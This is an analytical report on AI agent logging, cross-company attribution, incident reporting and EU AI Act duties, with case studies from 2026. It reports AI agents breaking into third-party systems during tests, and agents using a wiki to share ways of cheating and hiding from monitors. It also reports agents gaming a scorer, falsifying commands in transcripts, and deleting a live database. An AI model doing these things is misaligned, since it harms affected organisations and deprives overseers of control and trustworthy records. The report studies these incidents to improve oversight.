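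Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act requires certain systems to keep logs but does not require the logs to be tamper-proof. Its author, who is developing a signing tool, argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it undetected. This seems too strong when several companies keep logs. If the agent provider's unsigned entry and the payment service's log agree on the amount, account and time, that is some evidence that nobody changed them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz apply the same idea by treating the agent's records as only partly trustworthy and comparing them with those of the services it called.

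### What an auditor could decide from the record

Nian and colleagues consider protecting a log one of five conditions necessary for a defensible audit. They write the auditor's verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action, *c* is its context, *ν* is whether it complied with a stated policy, *r* is who or what was responsible, and *σ* is how well the record is protected. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record.

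| Property | The auditor's question | How it could fail in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (*s*) | What happened? | The log shows a payment request but not the account number |
| Lifecycle coverage (*c*) | In what context? | The log leaves out that the software blocked a first attempt and the agent tried again |
| Policy checkability (*ν*) | Did the action follow the rules? | Nobody logged whether the clerk approved the new account |
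| Responsibility attribution (*r*) | Who or what was responsible? | The log shows the manufacturer's credential but not the agent that used it |
| Evidence integrity (*σ*) | Can the auditor trust the record? | An employee could have edited the entries |

Nian and colleagues define measures for each property. For the first property, they separately measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details kept for each one. A log that lists every payment request without amounts or accounts scores perfectly on the first measure and close to zero on the second. A company would have to set its own minimum scores, because the paper gives no guidance on them.

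The paper's main formal result concerns rules that a computer can check, such as "no payment to a new account without a person's approval". An auditor can decide whether the agent followed such a rule only if every field needed to check it appears somewhere in the relevant records. If even one field is missing from all of them, the outcome is *undecidable* rather than "complied" or "violated", however many events the company logged.

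The proof is short and the result is admittedly not deep, but it matters for joined records because the fields needed to check one rule may be in several companies' logs. To check the rule about new accounts, an auditor needs the account that received the money, which the payment service has; the accounts the supplier used before, which the manufacturer has; and any approval, which may be only in the agent provider's log. Even if each company kept an excellent log, the auditor might be unable to tell whether the rule was followed until someone combined the three.

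Rules that depend on meaning are harder to check. Nian and colleagues don't claim that they can check a rule such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", even with a complete record.

The paper supports its position with three sets of evidence. The first comes from Agent Audit, a program that scans source code for security problems without running it. It reported 617 findings in six prominent open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The paper argues that projects with such basic security problems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

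That is plausible, but the scan did not measure the quality of anyone's logs. The count may also be too high. A later version of the program produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, and automatic sorting classified 615 of them as likely false positives. The program put 134 of the original 617 findings in its highest confidence tier, and 134 is probably the safer number to use.

The second set of evidence suggests that good records need not slow agents down noticeably. Aegis, another tool from the same researchers, sits between an agent and the tools it calls. It checks each call against a set of policies before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. This took a median of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 calls, and 99% of the calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one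 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

These results make it hard to argue that logging every tool call is too slow, but they are much less informative about joining logs. Aegis records which agent made a call and the call's session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it. Nian and colleagues list this among their open problems. They also ask how several companies, each with part of the evidence, could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole record.

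The authors built all the tools they tested, examined only open-source systems and did not carry out a complete audit. They offer a one-page *Auditability Card* that companies could use now, with a question for each of the five properties and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. In answering the sixth question for Aegis, they say it has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

### When only the text survives

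People often copy text written by agents into emails and reports, which separates it from any log. To address this, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested whether the agent that wrote each part could be identified from the text alone.

Each agent in the system has a secret key. A language model writes by choosing one *token* (a word or part of a word) after another, and the key makes some choices slightly more likely. Readers can't see the resulting pattern, but an auditor with a registry of the keys can measure it. The auditor's software moves along the text, scores each stretch against every key and marks a boundary where the best match changes. The pattern did not significantly reduce the model's accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

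The first experiment used conversations among four to six agents that worked in a chain, in a tree or around a central agent. The method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. Two ordinary language models, given only the text, assigned at most 32% correctly. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted so that each agent had its own key, did nearly as well as the new method in the smallest groups, with up to 84%.

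The second experiment, which was closer to an investigation, used transcripts of failed tasks in which people had already marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. The researchers removed the agents' names and compared three ways of having a language model find the agent at fault, with and without using the hidden pattern.

| Method of analysis | Complete transcript | Names removed | Names removed, hidden pattern used |
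|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole transcript at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Go through it step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Repeatedly narrow it down by halves | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

The hidden pattern restored a substantial part of the accuracy lost when names were missing, but the analysis still identified the wrong agent more than three-quarters of the time and found the exact step that caused the failure in at most 15% of cases. An investigator might use such a result as a lead, but it would be a poor basis for blaming a company.

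The method also depends on every agent using its key while it writes. The experiments did not cover attempts to remove or forge the pattern, and heavy rewriting gradually erases it. The method would help little with the payment itself, because an amount and an account number leave almost no room for a statistical pattern. The auditor also needs a registry that matches every agent to its key, and somebody would have to maintain it.

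### Who would issue the identifiers

A company that controls all its agents can assign them whatever identifiers it likes. Reid and colleagues contrast this with two situations. In the first, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them can control the whole system alone. In the second, agents meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority. The invoice case is somewhere in between, because the manufacturer has contracts with both the agent provider and the payment service, but those two companies may have no agreement with each other.

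The agent provider is best placed to assign an identification number to each copy of an agent, because its software starts and stops them. Some copies may exist for only a few seconds, so registering each one with a public office would be impractical. But a number assigned by the provider means little to a payment service that has no record of that provider.

A public register could help with that. In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, its declared capabilities and its compliance certificates. It might work for a register to list providers and products, while each provider numbers its own running copies. People who run their own agents on open-weight models would still be a problem, because they would issue their own identifiers and might not register at all.

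Kuehlewind and Birkholz leave each organisation to issue identifiers and credentials to agents. An agent's identifier is valid within a *trust domain*, roughly the group of systems that accept identities from the same issuer. Its credential is normally short-lived and is tied to a cryptographic key. They would like the credential to indicate that its holder is an AI agent, so that a payment service could distinguish it from a person or an ordinary program, but they leave the vocabulary for this to a separate specification.

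Records are harder to join when an action crosses from one trust domain to another. "Agent-42" may identify one running program at the agent provider, but the payment service may have no agent by that name in its records, or a different one. The service has to decide whether to trust the issuer in the other domain, and the credential that crosses the boundary has to preserve the names of everyone earlier in the chain. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want both sides to record the crossing clearly enough that either can understand it without access to the other's systems. They don't yet specify how to do this. The field names in their examples are placeholders, and much of the detail depends on unfinished specifications.

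Companies also have good reasons not to send the whole chain. The request number and the list of earlier participants would reveal to the payment service which other companies the manufacturer uses and roughly how large and complex its process is. If many services received the same identifiers, they could combine their logs to follow a person's activities. The draft therefore allows a company to replace the chain at its boundary with a code that can be translated only with that company's records.

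This protects privacy but makes the joined record depend on one company. If the agent provider deletes the translation after 30 days or goes out of business, the payment service has a code that nobody can interpret. The draft also offers the option of encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. That seems better for investigations, because the payment service would keep the link without being able to use it for its own purposes. But someone has to choose the auditor in advance, and Cobbe and colleagues observed that companies in a supply chain often don't know whom they will have to answer to.

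Even a finished version of the design would depend on tool providers taking part. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened in its own system, or with companies that all collude to falsify the record.

### The logging standards

Two standards for AI logs are close to completion, but neither was final when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reviewed them in June. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. According to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC), it describes common logging capabilities and requirements, along with an information model for logged events. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the EU AI Act.

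CEN's draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026. Its listed publication date is 30 May 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include logging, start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. If both dates hold, companies will have about six months to adapt to the finished standard.

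A shared information model could make two companies' logs easier to compare, but the European draft is mainly about the logs of a single AI system. It defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, in enough detail to check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The agent provider could meet that definition without sending a request number to the payment service. The draft's table of contents has sections on choosing events, storing logs and protecting them, but none on linking logs across organisations.

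One of its proposals would help with records that disappear too early. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This seems more sensible than keeping them for a fixed number of days. However, CEN defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and counts property damage only when it can lead to one of these. A manufacturer's loss of 48,000 euros would probably not qualify.

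## Who noticed and who reported in the incidents of 2026

The invoice case is invented, but in 2026 AI agents got into real systems whose owners had not chosen to use the agents. In the best-documented incident, the affected company noticed first. In others, the developer or a volunteer moderator did, and some of the news took months to reach anyone in authority.

The five incidents compared below all seem to have happened while companies were training or testing models, and four of them involved a developer's own tests. A developer that tests its own model is also the agent provider and deployer, so it holds most of the records that are split among three companies in the invoice case. These incidents should therefore have been easier to notice and report than most.

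### Five incidents

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym when they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

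That incident led Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. The instructions had wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments Anthropic was using. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much wider search later raised the count to four, all in Irregular's test environments.

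DseWiki is a dormant German programming website that anyone can edit. From late May, AI agents used it as a message board and made more than 15,000 edits. According to Fortune (2026), they exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

In June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* explains that the agent was trying to find information about public spending on medicines for an internal test. The agent viewed aggregate statistics and file names that were not meant for the public, but the portal held no individual patients' records.

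The fifth incident involved Google's model Gemini. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Records that settled what happened | Who told an authority | Time from the first known intrusion or edit |
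|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own logs, logs from an outside service and OpenAI's transcripts | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI told the EU's AI Office | At most 5 days until Hugging Face told law enforcement; 9 days until OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Anthropic's transcripts | Anthropic's account mentions no report | At least 88 days, for the earliest incident, until Anthropic told the organisations |
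| DseWiki | A moderator, who saw spam | The wiki's public edit history and server logs | Published accounts mention no report | 9 days until the moderator noticed; about 3 months until researchers linked the edits to OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI's records of its test runs | Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate | 83 days until OpenAI told Services Australia; 88 until the Directorate knew |
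| Gemini | Not given by Fischer and Presta | Not given | Not given | Nearly 2 months until Google told the public |

### Who noticed

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model sorts the company's security data to separate real signals from daily noise, and that several of these signals together revealed the break-in. The company could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model it ran on.

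OpenAI had received warnings weeks earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the employees on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, investigators found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI took the service offline and restricted its use, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Four days later, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's systems.

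OpenAI had enough information to see that something was wrong, so better logging alone would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how significant it was. It also accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI was also slow to connect its agents with the break-in after Hugging Face made it public. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, while investigating an alert about a separate attack on its own systems.

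Most of the other affected organisations did not notice the intrusions. The two that Anthropic reached had not detected them, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its account. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare portal, also missed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the official investigation to examine why the agency missed it.

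Someone can also notice a problem without realising that an AI agent caused it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model published malicious software on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic did not learn of this until its review in July. The moderator of DseWiki was in a similar position. According to a timeline on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the first posts appeared on the wiki on 24 May, and the moderator began cleaning up the spam on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week after 16 June, and researchers did not work out what the posts probably were until late August.

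Once one company had published its findings, others knew what to look for. OpenAI could compare Hugging Face's notice of 16 July with its own alert, and OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic's review. The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to check older training and test runs, where it found the Medicare breach. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had searched its sites for similar activity. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation believes that OpenAI operated the agents involved.

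This seems to me a strong argument for sharing at least the basic facts of an incident quickly.

### Whose records settled what happened

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face had the best records of the affected companies, but to reconstruct these actions it still had to match its own platform's logs with logs that the agents had left on an outside service where they ran code.

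Hugging Face also needed help to read that evidence. It first gave the logs to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A small company might have learned much less from the same logs.

The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. These details linked the two investigations, as the shared request number linked the records in the invoice case, although nobody had designed them for that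 purpose. If the agents had used a different account for each step, or if the companies had not talked to each other, finding the connection could have taken much longer.

Hugging Face's records showed what the agents had done but much less about why, which OpenAI's transcripts helped to explain. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and that 700 of them took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

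The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder had reported, based on OpenAI's first disclosure, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could cheat on tasks that were impossible to complete. A company that knew only the first explanation might concentrate on hiding the answers. With the second, it would also have reason to look for impossible tasks, which an affected party could not discover.

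However, the developer's transcripts were not completely reliable. In roughly 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though the falsified passages were small. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts, but a later investigator would also be reading falsified records. Hugging Face's logs were outside that test environment and could be used to check what the agents did there.

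The developers' records mattered much more in the Anthropic and Medicare incidents, because the affected organisations had not noticed anything. The developers could find these incidents only because they had kept their test records for long enough. Anthropic's review began at least 12 weeks after the earliest of its incidents, and OpenAI documented the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened. If the companies had deleted these records after 30 days, as they commonly do with business customers' text, they would probably not have found the incidents.

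Investigators found evidence linking the agents on DseWiki to OpenAI without the developer's records. The agents' posts and the wiki's server logs were public. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*, a Russian-language summary of a Reuters report, reports that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. The researchers also relied on the account names and on discussions of problems typical of AI tests. According to Fortune, the activity stopped abruptly after someone using OpenAI-linked addresses visited the wiki.

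No single clue proves who ran the agents, because anyone can choose an account name or rent a server from Microsoft. Together, the clues make a good case, and OpenAI later acknowledged the episode. The evidence was weaker on most of the other sites where volunteers found likely agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the volunteers counted at least 14 sites but could not link most of the new ones to any company, because the posts did not show who was running the agents.

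Public logs can also expose information that nobody meant to publish. According to a later Fortune article (2026), agents requested one page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times. Their requests appeared in the site's public statistics, along with one user's access key. The statistics helped researchers trace the agents, but anyone else could have taken the key.

### What outside evaluators can add

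Outside evaluators had different roles in these incidents. Irregular provided environments for Anthropic's tests, and Wijk and colleagues investigated OpenAI's agents after the event. In the Gemini case, the outside laboratory ran the test itself. An evaluator that runs a test has its own records and can, in principle, report what it sees without waiting for the developer.

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because the institute is part of the British government, a public body knew about the incident from the start, which was not true of any of the five main cases. In an initial search of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence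 that agents had hacked third parties.

An investigator invited by a company has less freedom. OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so Wijk and colleagues had to paraphrase other passages. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

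The researchers say they knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. I think this pressure is a reason to prefer investigators with a legal right of access, even if nothing went wrong in this case.

The team was originally due to spend two days at OpenAI. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a more complete set, so they spent six days there. The transcripts were so long that the team still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

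The terms of the investigation also excluded how OpenAI had detected and handled the incident. Wijk and colleagues could therefore explain how the agents cooperated, but not whether OpenAI should have noticed them earlier. The public has only OpenAI's own account of its June and July alerts to judge that by. A regulator would need to know whether a company should have noticed an incident earlier to decide whether it reported in time.

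According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies.

### From discovery to a report

The Medicare case has the most detailed public timeline because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The dates in the table below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except for the date when the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, learned of the breach. That date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

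| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the Directorate | 88 |
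| 19 September | By about this date, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 92 |

Bot Mutiny gives 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email, apparently because it counts from 18 June, the date of the breach in US time. When both events are dated in Australian time, the gap is 83 days.

OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of that period. It could most easily have avoided the 29-day delay between 12 August and its email. OpenAI attributed this delay to validating and investigating the facts, and later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Some delay is reasonable, since a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short first notice saying that the facts were still uncertain.

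Other notices that summer were much quicker. Anthropic identified its three incidents on Friday 24 July and contacted the organisations the following Monday. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the same day it found the credentials. The comparisons are imperfect, because OpenAI was searching billions of runs when it found the Medicare breach, and Hugging Face already knew about its own break-in. But both cases suggest that a company can send a useful warning within days.

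The recipient also caused some delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and four more days passed before they confirmed the vulnerability. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived. A reporting duty that names a staffed contact point would help with this delay, which was the smaller part of the problem.

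OpenAI emailed Services Australia, a government agency, because the agent had entered its portal. The email was a warning to an affected party rather than a report to an authority. Services Australia then told the Directorate. If the agent had entered a private company's website, the email might never have reached the government.

In the Hugging Face case, both companies reported the incident to an authority. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI later reported it to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that it remains unclear whether EU law required a report.

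DseWiki is the most disputed case. According to The Insider, two of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks before the researchers published their findings. Four others said attempts to widen the company's internal review had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that lawyers had obstructed the investigation and said it had disclosed relevant incidents. It also argued that DseWiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so did not belong in the report on that attack. That is a fair reason for leaving it out, but it doesn't explain why there was no separate report. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such events, and in September it revealed six other cases of agents misbehaving.

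### Incidents in ordinary use

When a customer uses an agent, the developer may have no reason to examine the transcript and may already have deleted it. Two other incidents, both outside developers' tests, became known through the people directly affected.

PocketOS, a car-rental software company, deployed the coding agent that deleted its live database in April, and it also suffered much of the harm. It noticed because its service stopped working properly, and its founder, Jer Crane, made the event public. The rental businesses that had lost their reservations could tell something was wrong, but they would have had to ask PocketOS for the cause.

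In the second incident, an agent created and edited Wikipedia articles. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that volunteer editors caught and banned the agent, which then published blog posts complaining about the ban. The harm was too minor for anyone to expect a report to a regulator, but the editors had to find the agent themselves, as DseWiki's moderator did.

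Both of these events were visible, because a business stops when its database disappears and Wikipedia publishes every edit. The misdirected payment in the invoice case would look like an ordinary transfer until the supplier complained, so it is probably closer to Anthropic's incidents, in which the affected organisations noticed nothing. Unlike in those incidents, no developer would be reviewing the run.

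### What the incident databases show

A handful of prominent cases cannot show how often companies report incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings that 328 companies made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must tell investors about their important risks, including those from AI, and may face legal liability for misleading statements.

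The comparison covers the 1,901 incidents involving a company that had made filings both before and after the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination and security vulnerabilities. They then checked whether the company's filings mentioned the incident's type of risk.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
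|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosing a type of risk is a low standard, since a general warning that chatbots can make mistakes may meet it. Far fewer companies disclosed the actual incidents. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, or at most 38.

Filings disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and attacks on the system, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to the disclosure rule, which covers only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Harm to outsiders counts only if it might cost the company money. By that standard, one customer's loss of 48,000 euros would be too small for a large agent provider to mention,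 although it could be serious for the customer.

The share of incidents involving an undisclosed risk depends partly on how finely one divides the risks. With seven broad categories instead of the 24 types, 42% of the incidents still involved a risk that the company never disclosed. Even when a mention of any AI harm counted as disclosure, the figure was 26%.

The study is evidence that rules written for investors are a poor substitute for incident reporting, but it cannot show how often companies report to regulators. Serious incident reports under the EU AI Act, for example, go to authorities and not to the public, so a company could have reported an incident properly without mentioning it to investors. The SEC's rules also don't cover many small companies that build or use agents.

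Separating providers from deployers also proved difficult. Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models to identify the providers and deployers in each incident from its record and the articles it cited, then measured how well the models agreed. Agreement was between 0.86 and 0.92 for providers but between 0.66 and 0.84 for deployers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Journalists probably name the company that provides an AI product more clearly than the organisation that uses it. Any comparison of how the two groups behave has to allow for the lower agreement on deployers.

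In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied how companies respond publicly after something goes wrong. They used 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors build mostly from news articles. A direct public acknowledgement by the developer or deployer was enough to count as a response. Since the database began recording responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

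Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Many incidents in which a large technology company was both developer and deployer led to few or no formal responses. Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI got more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation rather than just a blog post. Hugging Face's experience fits that pattern. An individual whose agent had misdirected a payment might get much less attention.

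Both studies share the bias of their sources. An event enters such a database only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and makes it public, and a journalist then finds it interesting enough to cover. For example, chatbots might insult 100 people and agents might misdirect 100 payments. If the press reports 40 of the insults and two of the misdirected payments, insults will look 20 times as common in the database, and counting more news stories would not correct this.

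News reports also tend to lack technical detail. Richards and colleagues mention one exception, the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Public bodies investigated that crash and published their findings, which a researcher used to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational as well as technical problems. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation.

Automated collection can introduce errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories into incidents. The monitor supplied 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected. It has at least two entries for DseWiki, both with summaries written by AI. The agents' activity began in May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's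 *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024.

Allmendinger and colleagues merged duplicates before counting. Wrong dates could still affect the study, since it depends on which filings came before an incident, but the results held whether they used the date the harm began or the date in the database.

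## Who must log and report under European Union law

In the European Union, the duties to log and report an agent's actions depend mainly on the agent's purpose. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest requirements on *high-risk* systems. It does not require companies that sell and use agents outside that category to keep logs or report incidents, even when an agent loses a lot of money. Separate rules cover the developers of the most capable models.

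### Roles and risk categories

The Act defines a *provider* as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name (current text, reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In the invoice case, the software company that sells the agent is the provider, and the manufacturer is the *deployer*. The company that trained the model is also a provider, but of a *general-purpose AI model*. The Act does not list the payment service as an operator.

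*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those for lifts and medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists the annex's eight areas, which do not include paying a company's bills: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

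Whether an AI system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider states. The European Commission's draft classification guidelines, which it opened for consultation on 19 May 2026, treat that stated purpose as the main test, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The same software could therefore be high-risk if sold for sorting job applications but not if sold for sorting invoices.

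### Keeping logs

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and allow both the provider and the deployer to monitor the system in use. The Act lists what a log must contain only for certain biometric systems. The provider of a high-risk agent otherwise has to decide for itself whether to record tool calls, approvals or the number that would link its log to another company's.

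Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. The period must suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer. Other laws, especially on data protection, can also change it. If a regulator makes a reasoned request for the logs, the provider must also give it access.

Each of these duties covers only logs under the company's control. If a model runs on its developer's servers and the developer deletes the full reasoning after 30 days, the agent provider has probably not broken Article 19, because it never had that record. The developer has not broken it either, because it is not the provider of the high-risk system. The Act is much stricter about design documents, which the provider must keep for ten years. An investigator could therefore learn how an agent was supposed to work long after the records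 of what it did were deleted.

### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

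When the deployer of a high-risk system identifies a serious incident, Article 26(5) requires it to immediately inform first the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator for products on sale. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

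Even before any serious harm occurs, the deployer must also stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights. Regulators should therefore learn of some near misses, although the Act has no general duty to report them.

Article 73 requires the provider to report to the regulator in the country where the incident occurred as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the reporting deadlines.

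| Type of serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, or a *widespread infringement* (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states) | 2 days after the company becomes aware |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

The company can send an incomplete report first and fill in the details later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the regulator before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance lists changes to log files among the alterations to consider. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

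The Act is slightly unclear about when the deadline starts. In its text, the deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, while in the draft guidance it runs from when the provider becomes aware. If a deployer kept quiet for a month, the provider could still have 15 days left under the guidance, but the deployer would have broken its own duty to tell the provider at once.

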